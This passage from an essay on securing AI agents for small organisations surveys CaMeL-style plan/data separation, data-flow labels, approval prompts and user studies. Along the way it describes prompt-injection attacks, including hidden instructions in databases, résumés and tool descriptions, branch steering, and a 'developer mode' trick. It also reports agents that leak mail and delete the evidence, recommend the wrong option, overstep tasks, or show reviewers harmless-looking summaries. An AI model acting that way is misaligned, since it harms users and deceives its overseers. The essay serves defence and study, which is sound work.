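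The policy for email shows how much can depend on one classification. It combines Internal data with sending outside, and both modes reject it in combination with any other policy in the catalogue. The software would therefore refuse to start the mail-summary pipeline, even though the summary never leaves the charity. The team could define a narrower tool that can email only the team's own address, and classify it as internal. But the web search would still send something derived from private mail to an outside service, so the software would still reject the pipeline.

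During a session, the software also looks up the classification of each file or record that the agent opens. In one scenario, an agent reads public documents and a product catalogue, then posts a summary to Slack, and the software allows everything. In another, the agent also reads salary data, so the software blocks its next upload to the cloud and ends the session. According to the published rules, neither session could have started, because the tools for reading files and databases count as Confidential, and Slack and the cloud service send data outside. The scenarios show how the check during a session works, but not how often it would catch something that the check before the session missed.

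Schneider and colleagues defend strictness by arguing that people can notice and correct a wrongly blocked task but can't undo a leak. That is a good argument for a bank with a security team that refines the policies, but a small charity whose software rejects its first five ideas may switch to a tool without such checks.

### Separating the plan from the data

The budgets treat everything the model writes as suspect because they can't trace which text influenced it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids this by having a model write the plan before anything untrusted arrives. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models, an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request without ever seeing the data, while the quarantined model reads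 the data but has no tools.

For the grants team, the program might be:

1. Fetch the new messages.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the name of the organization in each message.
3. Search the web for each name.
4. Ask the quarantined model to summarize the messages and search results.
5. Email the summary to the team's address.

A message containing an instruction to forward last month's applications reaches only the quarantined model. It may corrupt the summary or produce a strange name, but it can't add a step to the program. As in a spreadsheet or workflow, the connections are fixed before any data arrives, although here a model chose them.

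An attacker could still interfere with the values the program handles. Suppose the team asks the agent to send a form to whoever requested one. The quarantined model must take the address from a message, and a stranger might trick it into choosing the wrong one. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these labels at every tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes such a case, in which an address from an untrusted email keeps the label "untrusted". A rule can then block the message or have the user confirm the address.

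Fixing the plan reduces flexibility, as it did on the canvas. The program won't look up an applicant's earlier email unless the privileged model included that step in the plan. CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests like "do what the treasurer's email asks", because the steps are in the untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation. It also describes branch steering, in which an outsider controls which part of the approved plan runs without changing the plan itself. For example, if the program alerts the whole team when a message is urgent, a stranger can set off the alert by sending a message that sounds urgent.

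A plan's reliability also depends on the tool descriptions given to the model that writes it. The privileged model has to write code that parses a tool's output without seeing any of that output. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add the output format to every tool description before their agents worked reasonably well. A malicious description could also influence the plan. *SPA* (2026) has the model plan with generic tools, such as "search mail", and matches them to installed tools afterwards, so the installed tools' descriptions never reach the planner.

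### When one protected agent calls another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also asked whether several agents are safe together if CaMeL protects each one. They built a group in which a coordinator could call an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends messages. A user asked the group to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

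The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and planned an extra email. Each agent followed its own rules, but the "untrusted" label was lost when the summary passed between them. This could happen wherever a workflow passes text to another team's agent, as Copilot Studio allows.

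The solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planner. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when it protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL.

The average covers models with very different results. Without protection, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had no successful attacks to prevent for GPT-5.5 in this test. However, the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model have had some success against every leading model.

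On 112 harmless industrial tasks, protecting each agent separately reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Better models apparently write better plans, so the reductions may keep shrinking. These tests used no rules about who may receive data. Such rules would block more attacks and probably more useful work.

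### Checks before the run and during it

SORASCS could check everything before the run because the diagram and the declarations were complete by then. CaMeL's written plan allows some of this checking for agents too. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of all its possible paths. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram for paths that break the rules. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the path and tries to repair the plan before any tool has run, so no actions have to be undone.

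In this way, Nikolaou and colleagues could fully check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for a set of standard tasks. The other six depended on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment.

Checking the whole plan also allows rules about order and completion, like the brain-imaging rule about alignment. For example, a security team might require that an agent get approval before it disconnects a computer, and that it eventually close every incident report it opens. The researchers wrote seven such rules and an unsafe plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the comparison was bound to favour CaMeLoT, but it does show what checking tool calls one at a time misses.

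The table shows which facts each method can use before the agent runs and which it needs the run for.

| Method | Before the run | Only during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Which of the three properties the tools and settings provide | Whether a person approves an action |
| Hazard analysis | Whether the rules prevent leaks in a formal model | The labels on the data that the agent reads |
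| ChainCaps | Obvious errors in the manifests | The budget of each piece of data |
| Clearance and taint | Whether the declared policies fit together | The classification of the files opened |
| CaMeL with CaMeLoT | The order of steps, and where most values come from | Who may read a particular value |

An early check has to assume the worst when information is missing. CaMeLoT treats the description of a calendar event as untrusted because it might come from the user or from a stranger. A later check can take the actual author into account, but it may stop a job partway through. If the grants agent runs at 8 in the morning with nobody watching, the team might learn of the block only when no summary arrives.

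Nikolaou and colleagues also ran 97 harmless tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. CaMeL completed 49, blocked 26 and failed at the other 22 because the plan was wrong. CaMeLoT, with its repairs mostly turned off, completed 51 and blocked 24. A stronger model would probably write fewer bad plans. But the test included no attacks, so each system blocked about a quarter of the tasks for no benefit.

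### Who writes the labels and grants exceptions

With accurate labels, the grants team could keep applications away from strangers without knowing how a search tool works, but someone has to write the labels. Schneider and colleagues propose that each tool's developer write its policy, because developers know their tools best. Developers also prefer permissive policies, so the proposal has a central security team set minimum standards, but a small charity has no such team.

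Major companies' versions of these methods are mostly for programmers. Microsoft's Agent Framework includes a system of data-flow labels called FIDES, but it is experimental and works only in Python. Microsoft makes developers responsible for securing data flows and configuring tools in agents built with the framework.

The work divides fairly naturally between the charity and its tool suppliers. The charity knows better than any developer that applications may go only to the team, and it can express this without technical terms. For facts it can't check, such as what a search service does with queries, it relies on the tool's manifest, where a malicious supplier can lie. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* considers labels trustworthy for an organization's own tools, but says that an open market would need trusted vendors or certification.

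Even accurate labels can't help with data that bypasses the checker. Most of the attacks that still succeeded against ChainCaps used shell commands or a script that the agent wrote and ran later. These gaps are serious for skills, since many can apparently run shell commands. The operating system would have to restrict what scripts can read and send to close them.

All of these methods also need exceptions, or they would block too much legitimate work. ChainCaps accepts a signed token that permits one transfer of specific data. Meta's rule allows an agent to have all three properties if a human supervises it. The person who builds an OpenAI workspace agent can change its default approval requests, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

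A person has to decide whether to allow an exception. If ChainCaps blocks the email to the partner charity, the colleague who asked for it might see only that the agent read the mailbox earlier and is now trying to write to an outside address. An email that leaks an application would fit the same description, so the colleague has to read the draft to tell the difference.

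## What users learn from test runs and approval requests

Automatic checks leave some decisions to people, who have to judge from what the screen shows and how the agent has behaved before. Most users will probably test an agent as they would a spreadsheet, by running it a few times and reading the output.

### Twenty clean runs

A spreadsheet almost always gives the same result for the same marks, so the teacher has no reason to try them twice. Trying different marks is worthwhile, because a formula with an IF can be right for small numbers and wrong for large ones.

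An agent could summarize a set of messages correctly on one run and leave out an application on the next, so the grants team has to repeat its tests as well as vary them. Suppose the agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, and that the runs are independent, so that one result doesn't make another more or less likely. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is then

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

After 20 clean runs, the team can work out which failure rates would have made such a streak very unlikely. Setting the probability to 5% gives

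> (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%

After 20 mornings without a failure, a team can rule out only failure rates above 13.9%, at 95% confidence. An agent that fails on one morning in twenty would have a 36% chance of getting through its first 20 mornings without a failure.

| Clean runs | Time needed at one run per weekday | Highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
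|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 weeks | 13.9% |
| 59 | 12 weeks | 5% |
| 299 | 14 months | 1% |
| 2,995 | 11½ years | 0.1% |

The team may not care about a failure rate of 13.9% if a failure means a clumsy sentence in the summary, but even 1% is far too high if it means sending an application to a stranger, because that would happen two or three times a year.

The team could test faster by replaying old messages with sending turned off, but 299 runs on the same ten messages mostly show how the agent handles those ten. Runs on ordinary mornings aren't fully independent either, since the team may receive only newsletters in January and forty long applications at once around a March deadline. Every change to the agent also restarts the count. If the team rewords an instruction after 12 of 20 runs, only the last 8 test the current agent, and even if all 8 are clean, its failure rate could still be as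 high as 31.2%.

A run can also look clean because nobody noticed a failure. If the team notices only half of all failures, 20 runs that look clean are compatible with a failure rate as high as 27.8%. A missing application is easy to overlook because nothing in the summary shows that it is missing.

### Inputs that somebody else chooses

The calculation assumes that later messages resemble the ones in the tests, and an attacker can make sure they don't. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HAT-Lab, a set of nine simulated tasks that people do with an agent's help. The researchers planted something misleading in each task, such as a hidden instruction in a résumé to favour that candidate. The planted material misled an agent running on GPT-4o in 98.9% of attempts.

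Such an agent might handle 299 ordinary résumés without a mistake. Its user could correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 1% of ordinary résumés, but would still not know how it handles the résumé with the hidden note.

Newer models resist many of these attacks, as GPT-5.5 did in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. But a low success rate offers less protection when the attacker can keep trying. If an attack works once in 200 attempts, an attacker who sends 200 messages has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can also practise on another copy of the same model and send the charity only what worked. Testing the agent against known attacks is worthwhile, but shows only how it handles those attacks.

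Test runs can themselves do harm. The medical trainers in the 2017 interviews could experiment freely because their patient was a manikin, but a test run of a mail agent may send real mail.

### Workflows that ran but compared nothing

Testing helps only if people recognize a bad result. *ChainBuddy* (Zhang and Arawjo, 2024) examined whether they do by comparing users' ratings of their own work with independent experts' ratings. ChainBuddy is an assistant for ChainForge, a canvas on which people test how language models respond to different prompts. The user describes an aim and answers a few questions, and the assistant drafts a workflow in 10 to 20 seconds.

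Twelve people each built one workflow with the assistant and one without it. One task involved a tool for making emails more professional, and the other a tool for turning long paragraphs into tweets. In both, the researchers told participants to build a workflow that compared prompts to find the best one. They had already seen a workflow structured much like the solution in a tutorial.

Participants rated their success about equally with and without the assistant, but six experts who didn't know which workflows had been built with its help rated the assisted ones much higher. The point of the task was to compare two prompts. Two thirds of the unassisted workflows failed to do this, as did one assisted workflow.

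A workflow with a single prompt can run without error and return good emails even though it lacks the comparison, so users can't find the fault by running it and reading the emails. The participants also did little to look for faults. Without the assistant, only one of them ran an automatic evaluation of the results, compared with half when they had it.

But the assistant didn't make people better judges. Eight of the twelve participants made only minimal changes to what it gave them. In one case, it built a workflow that failed to compare prompts, and the participant apparently couldn't find and fix the mistake.

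Zhang and Arawjo compare their result to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who lack the skill to do something well also lack the skill to judge how well they did it. But participants had at most 12 minutes per task, so they may have meant that they did well for the time available. The experts also agreed only moderately in their ratings. The missing comparisons are harder to explain in these ways, because anyone can check whether a workflow contains two prompts.

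Few of these people were real novices. Ten of the twelve came from computer science or engineering, and all but one knew some Python. People without that background would probably find it at least as hard to spot what was missing.

### Fire rules that open the windows

In *Do Ambiguous Prompts Lead to Risky Behavior?*, Andrao, Morra and Schiavo (2026) studied people with much less technical experience. Fourteen adults with intellectual disabilities watched eight short videos of a home that responds automatically to events, and described in their own words the instruction that would produce each scene. The researchers collected 127 instructions and classified 56 as rules. They gave each rule to ChatGPT-4o with a list of the home's devices and a floor plan, and asked for pseudo-code, a simplified, readable form of a program.

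Two researchers judged whether each of the 56 programs would work in a real home and found errors in 19 (34%). Six of these had direct implications for safety. Five reacted to fire or smoke by opening all the doors and windows and turning on the ceiling lights, which could spread the fire. The sixth locked the bathroom door until a sensor detected movement inside, which could trap someone.

One participant wrote only "you have to warn if the house is on fire". The program did send a warning, but ChatGPT also added steps involving the doors and windows. Another participant wanted the fireplace lit on a cold night and got a program that included an evacuation procedure. Neither participant would have had reason to expect these additions.

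A test might not reveal it either. If somebody set off the smoke sensor, the windows would open, and a person who believes that smoke should escape would count the test as a success. One participant had hoped for this, to keep a dog safe. Spotting the fault takes some knowledge of how fires spread. The bathroom rule would pass whenever the tester walked around inside, but could fail when somebody had fallen and lay still. To spot that fault, the tester would have to think of an accident that nobody would stage.

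The study doesn't measure how well the participants would have spotted these faults, because they never saw the programs. It also had no comparison group, so the errors may have little to do with disability. The researchers told ChatGPT to return only the code, which kept it from asking what a vague rule meant. Newer models might also make fewer mistakes. But people often leave similar gaps when they describe a job to an agent, and the model has to fill in the missing details.

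### Requests to share data

An approval request, like those in Workspace Agents, lets the user stop a mistake before it happens, but this protection depends on the user answering correctly.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each considered 20 requests in areas such as travel, health and finance, and decided which data the assistant could share with which tool. They could allow or refuse each item, once or permanently. In five of the 20 requests, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, which would be like asking for a passport number to book a domestic flight. Every request carried a warning that the assistant might ask for unnecessary data.

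No participant gave the appropriate answer for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the items. Most errors involved sharing too much.

Participants also picked out the data they thought a request needed. They agreed to share an unneeded item 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. Better information about what a task needs would therefore probably reduce oversharing a good deal but not end it.

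These figures need some caution. An answer counted as "appropriate" if it matched the researchers' list of what each tool needs. Participants withheld their social security number in almost half the cases where a tool needed it, and the researchers counted this as an error, though many people would call it sensible. The data was also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by sharing it. On the other hand, the researchers had asked about privacy beforehand to make people more careful and had warned them throughout, whereas a busy colleague clicking through a real request gets neither the questions nor the warnings.

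### Predicting the answer

If people answer badly and dislike the interruption, software could answer for them. Wu and colleagues built a system in which a language model predicts each person's choices from their earlier answers, some personal details, and recommendations based on people who chose similarly. They tested it on 7,563 decisions, leaving out the one-time answers.

| Test | Correct predictions |
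|---|---|
| All decisions | 85.1% |
| The 25.9% of decisions with the most confident predictions | 94.4% |
| Without the person's earlier answers | 66.9% |
| With earlier answers to 1–4 requests | 77.7% |
| Always predicting "allow" | 69.3% |

The last row follows from the paper's count of 5,244 permissions among the 7,563 decisions, though the paper doesn't include it. For a new user, the system is slightly less accurate than a program that allows everything. It becomes considerably more accurate once it has a few of the user's earlier answers.

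The system's mistakes matter more than you would expect from its average accuracy. It would have allowed 15.2% of what people had refused. If it acts only when it is confident, it makes fewer mistakes, but the user still has to answer about three requests in four. It is also most accurate where the stakes are lowest. It correctly predicted every decision about fitness goals but only 59.1% of those about payment details, where most of its mistakes were refusals of things people would have allowed.

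A more basic difficulty is that the system learns what people choose, and people in the same study often chose to share data that the task didn't need. A perfect predictor would repeat those choices without asking, so people would lose a moment when they might have noticed the habit. The problem may be worse outside a study. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

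*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that when participants set rules in advance, only 26 of their 140 rules settled a decision, while the other 114 told the agent to ask again later. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them themselves. Participants could hardly have done much better, because they had to write general rules without knowing which requests would come, and some categories contained both necessary and excessive actions.

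### Why people stop reading

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, and an attentive user would approve those too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

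A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to an account on the site Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, a model that judges each command automatically, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify asking users for approval less often, so it had a commercial reason to find them persuasive. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after approving many requests.

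The prompts themselves can also be at fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, nobody had reviewed the action, for example because the user had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, and the prompt doesn't show what that will do to the user's files.

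Some evidence is more favourable to human oversight. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone on websites with manipulative designs and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation, but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements showing that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. Perhaps they watch the course of the work and ignore the individual requests, which a small charity can't do if its agent runs before anyone arrives at the office.

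### When the agent misleads its user

HAT-Lab tests a harder case, in which the agent itself gives the user misleading information. The 303 participants, recruited online, each did three of the nine tasks. In the mail task, a malicious message caused the agent to reply with private information and then delete the evidence. In the travel task, a tool's description contained an instruction to inflate a competitor's price, so the agent recommended the wrong option with a convincing explanation.

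Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted the task when the agent produced something suspicious. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those given the notice, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20% for the reminder and 25% for the alert. The share who could also describe the attack correctly was 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

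The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others:

| Task | Noticed something with the notice | Noticed something with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Mail | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. A user can see at a glance that a cover letter looks odd, but has to compare prices or read through the mailbox to find out what went wrong in the other two tasks. This explanation is plausible, and worrying for agents that handle mail. The numbers are small, though. The paper reports inconsistent group sizes, and depending on which are right, only three to five people noticed something in the mail task with the alert.

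Every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how often people would have reported something unusual when nothing was wrong. Some people who saw the alert may have reported something unusual only because they remembered the alert. The share who could describe the attack is a better measure, and it did rise. But a real tool would have to detect the attack before it could show an alert, and it would also raise false alarms, which teach people to dismiss later alerts.

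Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. Some took these warnings as a sign that a careful system was protecting them. Participants who had said beforehand that they often check an AI's work noticed 8.26% of the attacks, compared with 8.22% for the others.

### How much is lack of expertise

Professionals did no better in HAT-Lab, which suggests that these failures don't come mainly from a lack of technical skill. With the notice, people with advanced computing expertise noticed something in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the others, and they also noticed less often with the other warnings. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take the process for granted. Differences of a few percentage points between groups of this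 size could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that professionals did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better.

People who build agents for others have similar blind spots. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Focused on the User, Overlooking the Risks*, interviewed 28 independent developers in China who had built agents on their own initiative. They included engineers, researchers, students, two teachers and a news worker. Eight mainly used platforms that need little or no code, such as Coze, n8n and Dify, while 13 built their own tools or called models directly.

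Only one of the 28 developers mentioned prompt injection without being asked. Several knew of related tricks, and one described a viewer who typed "developer mode" to a digital presenter and told it to meow 100 times, which it did. But when the developers talked about risk, they mostly meant wrong answers and harmful content, which their users would see and complain about. Thirteen acknowledged that they sent users' data to outside services or stored it without encryption. Twenty-one rarely read documents such as privacy policies before connecting a service, and one explained that they would need the service regardless of the document's contents.

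Some of the developers' habits were safer than their explanations suggested. Ten had put their agents on fixed workflows because they worried about unreliable answers. Fixed workflows also limit what a stranger's message can make an agent do, even if the developer never considered this.

The interviews relied on self-reports, and someone who doesn't mention prompt injection may still know about it. More importantly, only one of the 28 interviewees had a security background, and the experts in HAT-Lab had general computing expertise. Neither study tests whether security training would help. It might, since people who know that a résumé can contain a hidden instruction know what to look for.

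But training can't supply facts that the tool doesn't show. Thirteen of the developers called platforms opaque, and Zhang and colleagues argue that low-code tools obscure where data goes. A security expert who sees only "python3 setup.py" is no better informed than the charity's treasurer. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain why testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts either, because they presumably knew as much as they had at the start. It probably explains why people fail to imagine many faults, but much less about why they miss faults that the screen doesn't show.

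### What a preview would have to show

A preview before an agent goes into use can make up for some of this. Andrao and colleagues suggest translating generated code back into plain language, or simulating its effects, so that the user or a caregiver can check it. For the fire rule, the translation might be "If there is smoke, open every door and window." A caregiver who knows about fires would object, but a person who thinks smoke should escape would still accept it, so the preview would also need a rule from a fire-safety expert, as the brain-imaging software needed one about alignment. A similar check in ChainForge could flag a workflow that contains only one prompt and therefore compares nothing.

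One good summary is a poor preview for the grants team because it doesn't show how much the results vary between runs. The software could run the agent 20 times on last month's messages with sending turned off and report, for example, that 18 of the summaries included all 12 applications. It could also add a few messages with planted instructions and list every email the agent would have sent. The team would have to count the applications once to give the software the right answer, but wouldn't have to check 20 summaries for missing ones.

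### What an approval screen would have to show

Approval requests are harder to design because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out, the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The colleague who wants to email the youth club's opening hours to the partner charity could tell that email from a leaked application on a screen like this, with invented details:

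| On the screen | The opening hours | The leak |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The partner charity, which the team has written to before | A new address, first seen in a message this morning |
| Full text | Three lines of opening hours | Two paragraphs about an applicant |
| Closest source of the text | The youth club's website | An application from March |
| The team's last request | "Send the club's opening hours to our partner" | "Summarize the new messages" |
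| Effect | Nobody can take the email back | Nobody can take the email back |

The colleague can see that something is wrong with the leak without knowing what prompt injection is, because nobody asked for that email and the address came from a stranger. Checking also takes little effort, which seems to be why the alert worked in some of the HAT-Lab tasks.

The software already has most of this information. The agent has to specify the recipient and the text to send the email, and the software can search the mailbox for the address. The source of the text is less certain. Software can find a sentence copied from an application but could miss a paraphrase, so the email may draw on an application even if that row is blank. Data-flow labels could at least show that the model had read the mailbox.

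Whether the model or ordinary software writes the text on the screen also matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action and a panel explaining why the agent wants to take it. Both help against honest mistakes. But a model that has followed a stranger's instruction may describe the email as a routine reply, and the Singapore Consensus report mentions attacks designed to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. The facts in the table should therefore come from ordinary software, and any explanation from the model should be clearly marked as such. After the colleague approves, the software must send exactly the text on the screen, since researchers have described attacks in which the approved action differs from the action taken.

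What a click means also depends on the available answers. The guide proposes letting people edit an action as well as approve or reject it, and having the agent pause if nobody responds. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the colleague's only way to refuse is "deny", the agent may try to send the same paragraphs through the web search instead.

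Even this screen would probably fail if it appeared every morning. After a few months of harmless summaries, the team would approve the next one without reading it, and might do the same with an unusual email. Since the summary always goes to the same people, the team could set them as fixed recipients who need no daily approval, and review only emails to anyone else.
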